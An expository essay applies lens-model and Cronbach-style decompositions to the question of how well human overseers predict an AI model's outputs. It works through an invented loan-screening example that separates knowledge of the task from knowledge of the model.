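# Predicting an AI model's behavior: knowledge of the task and knowledge of the model

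## The question and the lens model

Predicting an AI model's behavior means stating in advance what the model will answer or do in a particular case. People who supervise AI systems do this whenever they decide that a system can handle a task alone or that its output needs a second look. The overseer is whoever must predict and judge the behavior, usually a person, and the target model is the AI system whose behavior is predicted. Knowing the right answers is a simpler way to predict a competent model than understanding the model itself, so an overseer may predict well without that understanding.

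Suppose a target model answers 95 of 100 arithmetic problems correctly. An overseer who has never observed the model solves the same problems, also gets 95 right, and uses these answers as predictions of the model's. At least 90 of the predictions must match the model's answers, because the two can differ only on problems that at least one of them got wrong, and there are at most ten of those.

This success may be enough if the overseer only wants to know whether the model can do routine sums. But the same predictions would be just as accurate for any other model with 95 correct answers, including one that fails on five entirely different problems, because they depend on nothing about the target model except the assumption that it is competent. The predictions are also wrong on the problems that the model gets wrong, which are the cases people want an overseer for.

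One exception is that a badly worded problem can mislead the overseer and the model in the same way, so the overseer predicts the model's error by making it too. This similarity lets the overseer predict some mistakes that knowledge of the task would not. But it fails wherever the two differ, and an overseer who relies on it gets no warning of where that happens. An overseer who knows the model can also predict errors they would never make themselves. For example, if they have noticed that the model drops the remainder in long division, they can correctly predict its wrong answer.

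A correct prediction can come from knowing the task, from resembling the target model, or from knowing the target model. The percentage of correct predictions doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating them requires comparing the information in each case with the correct answers, the model's answers and the overseer's predictions. Psychologists developed a way to make such comparisons in the 1950s and 1960s, while studying how human judgments come to agree with facts.

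### Brunswik's lens model and Todd's clinicians

The method grew out of research on perception. Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist, wanted to know how people use imperfect signs to judge what they cannot observe directly, such as an object's size or distance. The object produces many signs, and the observer combines them into one judgment, roughly as a lens gathers rays of light. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the analogy to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider. Unlike Heider, Brunswik was concerned with experiments and measurement.

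In 1955 Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond extended the lens model from perception to the judgments of clinical psychologists. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes one of the studies he used, which a student named Todd had done in 1954. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the patients' results on the Rorschach test, in which people report what they see in inkblots. The patients had also taken an IQ test, so Todd could compare every estimate with a score.

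A cue is a piece of information about a case that a judge can use; Todd's cues were features of the Rorschach results. The criterion is the correct answer the judge is trying to give, here the IQ score. Cue validity is the strength of the relation between a cue and the criterion (Brunswik called it ecological validity), and cue utilization is the strength of the relation between a cue and a judge's answers. Researchers usually express both as correlations across the cases, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Validity is a property of the task and utilization is a property of the judge, so the two can differ.

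In Todd's study, the median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the IQ scores was 0.47, which is respectable for estimates based on inkblots. The clinicians differed in the cues they used. Some relied on cues that had no validity, and others neglected valid cues. They also could not accurately describe how much weight they gave each cue, so Todd had to recover the weights from their estimates.

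Hammond did this with multiple regression, which finds the weighted sum of cues closest to a given set of answers. This weighted sum, or linear summary, is the usual way to describe a judge's policy, which is how the judge turns cues into answers. To test the summaries, Hammond built one for each clinician from 39 of the patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85.

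That number is far higher than the 0.47, so a formula with no access to the IQ scores predicted the clinicians much better than the clinicians predicted IQ. The formula did well because it used each clinician's own weights, including the weights on worthless cues. Someone who knew every patient's true IQ and expected the clinicians to report it would have done much worse. In this study, knowing the judge and knowing what was being judged led to measurably different predictions, and the difference was large because the clinicians were often wrong. When a target model is nearly always right, the two kinds of knowledge lead to nearly the same predictions and are hard to tell apart.

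### The lens model equation

Hammond and colleagues published an equation in 1964 that breaks a judge's accuracy into parts. Ledyard Tucker simplified it in the same year, and researchers have used Tucker's form since:

r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

The reasoning behind it is short. Let Y₁ be the criterion and Y₂ the judge's answers, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Regression divides each into a linear summary and a remainder:

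Y₁ = Ŷ₁ + e₁  and  Y₂ = Ŷ₂ + e₂

The remainder from a best-fitting weighted sum is uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both linear summaries. The criterion and the answers can then correlate only through their linear summaries or through their remainders. The first term of the equation measures the agreement between the summaries, and the second measures the agreement between the remainders. The R's and the square roots are the standard deviations of the two summaries and the two remainders, and they determine how much each kind of agreement counts.

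On the left, r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's answers and the criterion. R₁ is the correlation between the criterion and its linear summary. It measures how predictable the task is from the cues, and the judge cannot change it. If today's temperature and rainfall are only weakly related to tomorrow's weather, a forecaster with just those two cues will predict poorly even after combining them as well as possible.

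R₂ is the same quantity on the judge's side, the correlation between the judge's answers and the linear summary of them. It is usually called consistency, because R₂ is high when the judge applies the same weights in every case and falls when the weights vary. The name can mislead, because a judge who always follows the same complicated rule will answer identical cases identically but may still have a low R₂ if a weighted sum describes the rule badly. Hammond later used "consistency" only for repeated judgments of identical cases and called R₂ "cognitive control".

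G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two linear summaries. It is the accuracy the judge would have if the task were perfectly predictable from the cues and the judge were perfectly steady. A judge whose weights are proportional to those of the task has a G of 1. Dhami and Mumpower note that G can also be high when the weights differ, if the cues correlate strongly with each other. For example, if two cues nearly always rise and fall together, a judge who uses only one of them will have a high G on a task that depends only on the other.

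C, the correlation between the two remainders, measures agreement that the linear summaries miss. The judge may have picked up a curved relationship or a combination of cues that no weighted sum can express, or used a cue that the investigators left off their list. Todd's study seems to contain an example. The clinicians' median accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.64 when they could also read the patients' verbal responses to the inkblots, but R₁ for the four most valid cues was only 0.479. If that value holds for the same patients, the first term of the equation supplied at most 0.479, and the term containing C must have supplied at least 0.16. R₁, which researchers often describe as a ceiling on accuracy, is one only when C is close to zero.

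The equation holds algebraically for any set of numbers, whether or not a judge's thinking resembles a weighted sum. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, object that one fixed set of weights cannot show when a judge switches from one cue to another. The limits of linear summaries are discussed later for language models.

### What the terms reveal about human judges

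The equation was designed to explain why groups of judges reach similar or different accuracy. Hammond, Hursch and Todd first applied it in 1964, to data that L. C. Grebstein had published the year before. In Grebstein's study, three groups of clinicians, from naive to sophisticated, predicted the IQ scores of 30 patients from 10 Rorschach cues, and he concluded that performance did not improve with experience. Dhami and Mumpower report that the reanalysis found a difference between the groups in G, but not in consistency or C. The more sophisticated clinicians' cue utilization was closer to the cue validities. Experience was therefore associated with a better sense of which cues matter, which could not be seen from overall accuracy.

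The reanalysis also put R₁ at 0.79, well above what the clinicians achieved, and treated this as the upper limit for the task. But a regression with 10 cues and only 30 patients will fit partly by chance, and the standard adjustment for the number of cues lowers 0.79 to about 0.65. The same problem affects any study, of people or of AI models, that estimates many weights from few cases.

A more recent experiment with nurses had a similar result. The nurses assessed patients' risk less accurately from physical simulations of patients than from written case descriptions. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* reports that their consistency was the same in both conditions but G was lower with the simulations, meaning that the way they used the vital signs matched less closely how those signs relate to the outcome.

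*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) is a meta-analysis of 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. Mean accuracy was 0.55, with mean values of 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R₁, 0.80 for R₂ and 0.05 for C. (The version published in 2008 uses a slightly different collection, 249 tasks from 86 papers, with a mean accuracy of 0.56.) Putting the four averages into the equation gives 0.53, which is close to the observed 0.55 but need not equal it, because multiplying averages can give a different result from averaging the products. On the whole, people weighed the cues about right. They lost accuracy because the cues were imperfect, they applied their own policies unevenly, and the match (G) was still below 1.

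Replacing each judge with a linear model of that judge's own judgments removes the inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that this would raise mean accuracy from 0.55 to 0.64.

These averages somewhat overstate how well people judge, because most of the tasks came from laboratory experiments in which participants practiced over many trials, usually with feedback. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, excluded every study with feedback or a chance to learn during the task, reasoning that managers and physicians seldom find out whether they were right. Their averages are lower, as are the averages for tasks without learning trials in the earlier collection.

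| Studies | Accuracy (r) | Match (G) | Task predictability (R₁) | Consistency (R₂) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karelaia and Hogarth, all 259 tasks | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, 67 tasks without learning trials | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 49 tasks without feedback | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 | left out |

The figures in the last row are corrected only for differences in sample size. Further corrections, chiefly for unreliable measurement, raise accuracy to 0.45 and G to 0.77. Even so, consistency hardly differs between the table's rows, while G drops from 0.81 to 0.63. Which row is the better guide for an overseer depends on whether, after each prediction, the overseer sees what the target model did.

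Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the mean G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. The text that a language model reads can contain far more than three cues, so matching its policy is likely to be harder than most of the tasks in these experiments. C averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. It was also higher when judges had to identify the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth interpret the second difference as a sign that judges were relying on information missing from the investigators' models. A low average C therefore doesn't justify ignoring the term, especially when the overseer is experienced.

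### The target model in place of the criterion

The algebra does not require Y₁ to be a fact about the world, as Hammond saw early on. In another study from 1954, a student named Herring asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. No objective outcome was available, so Hammond compared the linear summary of a physician's judgments with that of a psychologist's.

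The same substitution works for an AI model. Suppose a model estimates the IQ of Todd's 78 patients from their Rorschach cues, and a clinician has to predict the model's estimates. The model's estimates replace the criterion, and the clinician's predictions replace the judgments. Accuracy, r, becomes the correlation between the clinician's predictions and the model's estimates. R₁ measures how closely the model's estimates follow a weighted sum of the cues, and R₂ does the same for the clinician's predictions. G is the correlation between the two sums. C reflects anything else the predictions and the estimates share, such as a reaction to some detail of a patient's wording that nobody listed as a cue.

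The averages for human judges do not apply to this case. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies in which one person's judgments served as the criterion for another's, so their figures are for people predicting facts. Predicting another person's judgments may be easier or harder.

The substitution also has a drawback, because the equation no longer includes the true IQ scores. Suppose that the model gives weight to a worthless cue, and that one clinician knows this and allows for it when predicting the model's estimates. This clinician will have a high G. If the model's other weights are sound, a second clinician, who knows nothing about the model and predicts the IQ that the valid cues suggest, will also have a fairly high G. A third, who mistakenly gives weight to the same worthless cue, may have a high G by predicting the estimates they would make themselves. A researcher needs the clinicians'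 own estimates of IQ, as well as their predictions, to tell the third from the first. Telling the first from the second requires the true scores, which let the researcher divide G into a part that the task accounts for and a part specific to the model.

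## A worked example: two overseers of a loan-screening model

This example uses invented numbers to show how to divide G. Suppose a lender uses an AI model to score loan applications, and an overseer must predict the scores. Each application contains three cues: income, length of credit history and years at the current address. The criterion is how well the applicant later repays. The division of G is not a published index, but each step is ordinary regression algebra.

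All three cues are standardized, so 0 means an average applicant and 1 means one standard deviation above average. For now, they are also uncorrelated, so applicants with long credit histories are no more likely than others to have stayed long at one address.

| | Income | Credit history | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Target model | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Overseer A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
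| Overseer B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

Years at the address have no bearing on repayment, but the model gives them weight anyway and makes too little use of credit history. Overseer A knows what makes borrowers repay, has never studied the model, and expects it to be right. Overseer B has noticed that the model favors people who stay put, but overrates this. B's predictions depend more on the address than on income and almost ignore credit history. (B's weights are rounded. The calculations below use 0.5696, 0.0163 and 0.8218.)

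### Why both overseers score 0.856

G is the correlation between two weighted sums. To find it for A and the model, multiply the two sums together and average over all applicants:

(0.80·income + 0.60·history) × (0.80·income + 0.36·history + 0.48·address)

Products of two different cues, such as income times address, average to zero because the cues are uncorrelated. The square of each cue averages to 1 because the cues are standardized. Only the products of matching weights remain:

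0.80·0.80 + 0.60·0.36 + 0·0.48 = 0.640 + 0.216 = 0.856

This average is already the correlation, because each set of weights has length one (its squares add up to 1), so each weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1. For weights of any other length, the sum of products must be divided by both lengths. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example to check this against: X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. The products of the weights add up to 4 and each length is √5, so the correlation is 4/5.

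B's weights give 0.456 + 0.006 + 0.394, which is also 0.856.

The same calculation is known as cosine similarity. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used it on real loan data to compare the weights of five language models with the weights behind a German lender's past credit decisions. When the models had no guidance about the lender's policy, their cosine similarities to the lender ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, much lower than the invented model's similarity to its task. These figures are not exactly G, because cosine similarity ignores correlations between cues, and real loan data always contain some. For example, an applicant listed under one type of housing cannot be listed under another.

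Neither the overseers nor the model will follow their weights perfectly. Suppose each overseer has a consistency of 0.90, the model has a consistency of 0.95, and C is 0. The lens model equation then gives each overseer an observed correlation of 0.856 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.73. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that A and B understand the model equally well.

### Dividing the match

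Let T, M and O be the linear summaries of the task, the model and the overseer, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Regressing M on T divides the model's policy into a part that follows the task and a part that does not:

M = 0.856·T + 0.517·D

D is the model's departure from the task, also scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Because D is uncorrelated with T, its coefficient, the size of the departure, is √(1 − 0.856²), or 0.517. Subtracting 0.856 times the task's weights from the model's and dividing by 0.517 gives the weights of D: 0.22 for income, −0.30 for credit history and 0.93 for the address. Most of the departure is the extra weight on the address. Income has a weight in D because its weight in the model is 0.80, the same as in the task, rather than 0.856 times that, or 0.68.

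Correlating O with both sides of the equation gives the split:

G(overseer, model) = G(overseer, task) · G(model, task) + G(overseer, departure) · 0.517

The first product is the shared-task part of the match, which arises because the overseer and the model both follow the task. The second is the model-specific part, which arises because the overseer's predictions follow the model where it departs from the task. The split is exact, and it also holds for correlated cues once the correlations are recalculated. A precedent for this kind of analysis is Stewart's (1976) *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, which extended the lens model equation with a general procedure for breaking a correlation into components.

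A's match is 1 × 0.856 + 0 × 0.517, so all of it comes from the task. B's match is 0.465 × 0.856 + 0.885 × 0.517, or about 0.398 + 0.458, so more than half of it comes from following the model's departure.

A larger model-specific part is not always better. An overseer who knew the model's weights exactly would have a G of 1, with a shared-task part of 0.733 (0.856 squared) and a model-specific part of 0.267 (0.517 squared). B's model-specific part is larger, at 0.458, because B exaggerates the departure, but this exaggeration lowers B's shared-task part by more than it raises the model-specific part. The useful comparison is between B's correlation with the departure, 0.885, and the 0.517 that perfect knowledge would produce.

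| Overseer | Match with task | Match with departure | Shared-task part | Model-specific part | G with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0 | 0.856 | 0 | 0.856 |
| B | 0.465 | 0.885 | 0.398 | 0.458 | 0.856 |
| Knows the model's weights exactly | 0.856 | 0.517 | 0.733 | 0.267 | 1.000 |
| Weights all three cues equally | 0.808 | 0.493 | 0.692 | 0.255 | 0.947 |

The overseer in the last row, who counts every item in the file equally in the applicant's favor, does better than A or B and has nearly the same split as someone with perfect knowledge. This happens because the model, unlike the task, gives some weight to everything. A model-specific part above zero is therefore not enough to show that someone has studied the model. Dawes similarly found that in five sets of data, including psychiatric diagnoses and students' grades, equal weights predicted the facts better than linear models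 of the human judges did.

The split also matters when a lender combines overseers' predictions. A and B err in opposite directions, and B's weights were chosen so that averaging the two predictions cancels these errors exactly. With the consistencies above and unrelated remainders, the average would correlate at about 0.88 with the model's scores, compared with 0.77 for the average of A and a second overseer who also follows the task.

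### Applications on which the task and the model disagree

Suppose the lender approves everyone with an above-average score, and the cues follow a normal distribution. Two weighted sums with correlation G then fall on opposite sides of their averages in a fraction arccos(G)/π of cases, which is 17% when G is 0.856. If both overseers apply their weights without error, each predicts the model's decision correctly for 83% of applicants.

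A and B make mistakes about different applicants. One applicant has an average income, a credit history one standard deviation above average and time at the current address one standard deviation below. The task's weights give 0.60, so this person should get the loan. The model's weights give 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12, so it declines. B predicts the refusal, but A expects an approval. Another applicant has an above-average income, an average credit history and the same short time at the current address. The model's weights give 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32, so it correctly approves the loan. A predicts this, but B's weights give −0.25, so B expects a refusal.

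Over all applicants, A is right exactly when the model's decision matches the one the task calls for. B is right in every case where the two decisions differ and in 79% of the cases where they match. B gets all the differing cases right only because B overestimates how far the model departs from the task.

A test made up only of disagreements would therefore separate A from B immediately, but an overseer who learned how the cases had been chosen could score 100% by working out the correct decision and predicting the opposite. The test also needs some cases where the model is right, with results reported separately for the two groups of cases.

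It is not unusual for reasonable policies to disagree on about a sixth of cases. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, simulated simple rules for choosing the better of two options from three cues, such as weighting all cues equally or using only the best one. They ran 5,000 choices in each environment. Any two rules agreed on between 70% and 92% of the choices, and the agreement hardly depended on how predictable the environment was. In a random sample of 100 choices, two such rules would therefore disagree on about 8 to 30, which could be used to tell them apart.

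Yes-or-no decisions also depend on the cut-off, which G does not measure. Weller and Barkett found that, in the German credit data, GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% of 600 applicants as good risks and DeepSeek-v3.2 only 5.5%, although their accuracy was similar, at 48.3% and 52.5%. An overseer could know a model's weights exactly and still mispredict many of its decisions by assuming it used the lender's cut-off.

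### When the cues are correlated

In reality, people who have lived at one address for decades tend to be older and to have longer credit histories. Suppose these two cues correlate at 0.9 and every weight stays the same. The products of the two cues no longer average to zero, so the calculation needs extra terms. The average product of A's and the model's sums becomes

0.80·0.80 + 0.60·(0.36 + 0.9·0.48) = 1.115

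The correlation also raises the standard deviation of the model's scores to √(1 + 2·0.9·0.36·0.48), or 1.145. A's standard deviation stays at 1 because A does not use the address. A's G is therefore 1.115/1.145, or about 0.974.

A has learned nothing. The model still rewards years at the address, but most of the applicants it favors for this now also have long credit histories, which is why A favors them. When two people agree for different reasons, researchers on judgment call it false agreement. The size of the departure falls from 0.517 to 0.227, and the share of applicants for whom the task and the model give different answers falls from 17% to 7%.

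B's G also rises, to about 0.975. The shared-task part grows from 0.398 to 0.875 and the model-specific part shrinks from 0.458 to 0.100, even though B's knowledge hasn't changed. The split describes an overseer and a model on a particular set of cases, so it can't be carried over to another set with different correlations.

A high G can therefore fall when the applicant pool changes. If the lender expands into a city where many applicants have long credit histories but arrived recently, the correlation weakens and A's G drops toward 0.856, even though neither A nor the model has changed. With a correlation of −0.9, it would be only 0.72. Dawes places the same limit on the rule that different weightings give similar results, which seems to hold as long as the correlations between cues are not negative.

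This may be hard to see in experiments. All the field studies Karelaia and Hogarth collected had correlated cues, but 62% of the laboratory studies had none. The average G in their collection was lower with highly correlated cues (0.76) than with uncorrelated ones (0.89), and the number of cues did not fully explain the difference. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, which compares the same weights under different correlations. People may well arrive at worse weights when the cues are hard to tell apart.

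### An overseer who predicts by giving their own answers

Overseer C has never seen the model's scores. C believes that people who stay at one address are reliable borrowers, rates applicants accordingly, and assumes that any sensible model would do the same. By coincidence, C's weights are the same as B's.

C's predictions then have the same G as B's, the same split of 0.398 and 0.458, and the same perfect record where the task and the model disagree. Because the predictions are identical, no analysis of them can tell the two overseers apart. The model-specific part shows that the predictions follow the model's departure from the task, but not whether the overseer discovered that departure or shares it.

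As with the clinicians who predicted a model's IQ estimates, the researcher also needs the overseers' own ratings, in this case of each applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose B's own ratings follow the task's weights. The linear summaries of B's ratings and B's predictions then correlate at 0.465, while C's correlate at 1. The correlation between a predictor's own answers and its predictions of another's answers is called assumed similarity. If both sets of answers have a consistency of 0.90 and their remainders are unrelated, the observed values would be about 0.38 for B and 0.81 for C. C's could be higher if C remembered the earlier ratings and repeated them.

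The split can also account for the overseer's own answers. The researcher then removes from the model's policy everything that a combination of the task and the overseer's own policy can reproduce, rather than the task alone. This reduces C's 0.458 to zero and leaves B's figure unchanged. The same control exposes the overseer who weights everything equally, if that is also how they would judge applicants.

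The overseers should give their ratings before any contact with the model, since an overseer who sees it score long stays highly may come to believe that long stays matter. Even then, the control is strict, because an overseer who has studied the model closely will get no credit for that study if their own views happened to match its outputs from the start.

A second model can settle such cases. Suppose its weights are 0.80, 0.36 and −0.48, so that it penalizes long stays as strongly as the first model rewards them. C, who keeps giving the same answers, now has a G of only 0.07. B can notice the change and return to 0.856 by reversing the sign of the weight on the address. A scores 0.856 again without noticing the change, because both models depart from the task by the same amount. Changing the model therefore separates B from C, but the split is needed to show that A's steady success doesn't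 depend on knowledge of either model.

### When the split is unstable

The example assumes that every weight is known, but a researcher has to estimate all three sets. The task's weights are often the least certain, because repayment depends on much that is not in the file. Suppose the task's linear summary correlates with actual repayment at 0.60. With 50 loans, the standard error of each of the task's weights is about 0.2, on the scale of the table of weights. The estimated weight for address could then easily be 0.2 when the true weight is zero, which would make part of the model's departure look like part of the task. With 1,000 loans, the standard error falls to about 0.04. If credit history and address correlate at 0.9, the standard errors for those two weights are 2.3 times as large.

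Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. That would mean 45 to 60 cases for three cues and 300 to 400 for the 20 cues in the German credit data, or more once each category of housing or employment has its own weight. Dividing G reliably can take more cases than prediction does. Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid, so the task's weights are estimated only from approved applicants.

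Using the actual repayments in place of their linear summary credits A with knowledge of the model that A does not have. If the summary correlates with repayment at 0.60, A's summary does too, and the model's correlates with repayment at 0.514. The product of these two correlations is only 0.308, which leaves 0.548 of A's 0.856 to be counted as model-specific. The product misses most of what A and the model share because chance events also affect whether a borrower repays.

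Even when the weights are accurate, a sample with few disagreements between the task and the model gives an imprecise estimate of how well an overseer predicts them. A random sample of 100 applications contains about 17 disagreements. If an overseer predicts half of those correctly, the estimate has a margin of error of roughly 24 percentage points.

The problem is worst when the model nearly matches the task. If the two correlate at 0.99, the departure has a size of 0.141, and they give different answers for fewer than 5% of applicants. Perfect knowledge of the model would raise an overseer's G from A's 0.99 to 1, and the model-specific part would be only 0.02. The estimated direction of the departure is then mostly noise, because it comes from subtracting two nearly identical sets of weights and dividing the result by a small number. The same difficulty arises with goals instead of weights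 when two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training.

Adding more cases of the same kind helps only slowly. Choosing applications on which the model is likely to depart from the task helps faster, but the researcher must first estimate the model's weights from other applications. This selection also changes the correlations between the cues, so G calculated on the selected cases cannot be used as an estimate of G on ordinary ones.

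## People predicting people: Cronbach's analysis of empathy scores

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, psychologists tried to measure empathy by testing how well one person could predict another's answers to a personality questionnaire. Both people first filled it in about themselves. One of them, the judge, then filled it in again as they thought the other person would. The closer these predictions came to the other person's answers, the higher the judge's empathy score.

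Empathy scores were unreliable. In one study, judges who predicted one child well often did poorly with another, and the consistency of their scores was at most about 0.30. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), Lee Cronbach, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, traced much of the problem to the scoring, which combined several kinds of knowledge in one number. He published the analysis as a journal article in 1955.

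### The four components

Cronbach measured error by squaring the difference between each prediction and the real answer, adding up the squares for each person and averaging over the people predicted. Suppose a judge predicts k answers for each of N people. Let eₒᵢ be the error for person o on item i (the prediction minus the answer), ēₒ the judge's mean error for that person, ēᵢ the mean error on that item, and ē the mean of all the errors. Cronbach's equation is then:

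error = k·ē² + (k/N)·Σₒ(ēₒ − ē)² + Σᵢ(ēᵢ − ē)² + (1/N)·ΣₒΣᵢ(eₒᵢ − ēₒ − ēᵢ + ē)²

The first term is elevation, which is large when the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall. It may reflect only how the judge uses the rating scale.

The second is differential elevation, the error in judging which people give higher answers than others across the whole questionnaire. If every item is about morale, it depends on whether the judge knows who reports the highest morale. On other questionnaires, it may depend on knowing something trivial, such as who tends to agree with any statement.

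The third term, stereotype accuracy, concerns the average answer to each item. A judge does well on it by knowing which statements people in general accept or reject, and the word "stereotype" is meant neutrally. The last term, differential accuracy, concerns whether the judge knows on which items a particular person departs from the group's pattern, after allowing for that person's overall level. Despite their names, all four terms measure error, so zero is a perfect score.

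For example, suppose Ana and Ben rate three statements about themselves from 1 to 7, and two judges predict their ratings.

| | Enjoys parties | Plans ahead | Loses temper | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's answers | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben's answers | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Judge P, for Ana and for Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge Q, for Ana | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge Q, for Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Judge P predicts the average answer to each statement for both Ana and Ben. P's squared errors for each person are 1, 4 and 0, which total 5. Judge Q's are 0, 1 and 4, which also total 5.

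| Component | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 0 | 3 |
| Differential elevation | 3 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | 0 | 2 |
| Differential accuracy | 2 | 0 |
| Total error | 5 | 5 |

P's mean error is −1 for Ana and +1 for Ben, so differential elevation is (3/2)·(1 + 1) = 3. Q makes the same errors for both people, so Q correctly predicts every difference between Ana's and Ben's answers. But Q overestimates their answers by a point on average and does not know which statements people generally rate higher.

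P and Q would get the same score on an empathy test, although P could have made the same predictions without meeting either person. P could rely on typical answers, just as overseer A in the loan example predicted a model well from knowledge of the task, without having studied the model.

### How much of the accuracy came from typical answers

Cronbach tried the method on data from Cornell University, where eight applicants for interviewing jobs had interviewed one another. Each applicant then predicted how the others would describe the conversation, such as how much at ease they had felt. The applicants' predicted item averages had a mean correlation of 0.74 with the actual ones. The correlations measuring how well they could tell one person from another were mostly positive but low.

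Some judges were consistently worse than others on differential accuracy (reliability of 0.73 across items). This consistency came from how widely they spread their predictions (0.79) rather than from their ability to tell who would give the higher answer (0.18), so the low scores don't show a stable lack of insight. Cronbach used eight people and eight items, and presented these results as an illustration rather than a basis for general conclusions.

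Lorge and Diamond showed how easily judges can learn about people in general. They asked judges to estimate what proportion of people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated at 0.73 with the real proportions and the poorest judges' at 0.56. Lorge and Diamond then told the judges how difficult a few of the items were, but nothing about any individual test taker. The poorest judges' correlation rose to 0.73, equal to the best judges' earlier result, while the best judges' rose only to 0.77.

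Cronbach used this example to question a finding by Chowdry and Newcomb that group leaders estimate their groups' opinions better than other members do. The leaders may simply have used the right range of percentages. The example supports this only in part. A correlation does not change when every estimate moves up or down by the same amount, so the information must also have improved the judges' estimates of the items relative to one another.

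Cronbach found a similar problem in a report that people who predict others well are also easy to predict. If someone uses the rating scale in the usual way, elevation error will be small both in their predictions of others and in others' predictions of them. Predicting well and being easy to predict could therefore be correlated even among strangers.

### Why a poorly informed judge should differentiate less

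Differential elevation, stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy all have the same internal structure. On a single item, for instance, a judge's error in distinguishing people is

σ_y² + σ_x² − 2·r·σ_y·σ_x

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the people's real answers, σ_y is that of the judge's predictions, and r is the correlation between the two. Setting the derivative with respect to σ_y to zero gives the best spread for the predictions, σ_y = r·σ_x. A perfect judge should make the predictions vary as much as the answers do, and a judge with no valid information should predict the same answer for everyone.

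Suppose a teacher estimates pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16. The estimates have the right average, correlate at 0.40 with the real scores, and also have a standard deviation of 16. Their typical (root mean square) error is 17.5 points. Assigning every pupil the average would reduce the error to 16, even though the teacher's estimates contain real information. Shrinking the estimates toward the average until their standard deviation is 6.4 keeps the pupils in the same order and reduces the error to 14.7, the lowest error that rescaling can achieve.

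One of the Cornell judges lost accuracy this way despite knowing the pattern of average answers very well, with a correlation of 0.92. He expected the averages to have a standard deviation of 0.76, but it was really 0.44. By the formula above, his error was about 80% of what it would have been if he had expected no differences between the items.

Cronbach concluded that teachers should adapt their methods to differences between pupils only where they can judge those differences well. They can probably judge past achievement in arithmetic well, but not creative potential in art. He also cited N. L. Gage's evidence that judges predicted a stranger better by describing a typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual.

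The argument depends on how errors are scored. Shrinking the estimates reduces squared error, but a yes-or-no prediction can't be shrunk. If a model is right on 95% of problems overall and on 80% of those with a weak warning sign, the most accurate prediction is still that it will be right, even when the sign is present. An overseer who predicts this way will have good accuracy but never predict a failure, even though they could use the warning sign to choose which answers to check.

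### When it helps to assume that others are like oneself

People who don't know how others typically answer can still guess from their own answers. Psychologists call this projection, and for a long time they regarded it mainly as a mistake. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, reported four studies in which people thought a response was more common if they had given it themselves.

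A person's own answer is evidence of how other people will answer. Suppose that on each of many yes-or-no questions, 70% of people give the same answer, and a judge does not know which answer is popular. If the judge predicts that a randomly chosen person will give the judge's own answers, the predictions will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). That is better than the 50% from tossing a coin but worse than the 70% from knowing the popular answers.

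Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested how much people should project their own attitudes onto others. Participants predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse. Hoch modeled how much weight each participant should have given their own position relative to what else they knew about the target. Although participants already assumed a great deal of agreement, 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own positions even more.

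Of the participants predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses. Predictions were also less accurate for consumers, with a correlation between predicted and actual attitudes of 0.08, compared with 0.51 for spouses. Some participants overestimated how similar the target was to them but would still have predicted more accurately if they had projected more, because they had trouble finding other useful information and applying it consistently.

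Later work found that people project too much when predicting a broad population, as Hoch's work would suggest. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 personality statements and what percentage of adults would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed with it gave higher estimates than those who did not. Some of this difference is justified, so Krueger and Clement also checked whether students overestimated agreement more for statements they endorsed themselves. They did, with an average correlation of 0.16. Neither a warning about the bias nor seeing the true percentage after each estimate removed it.

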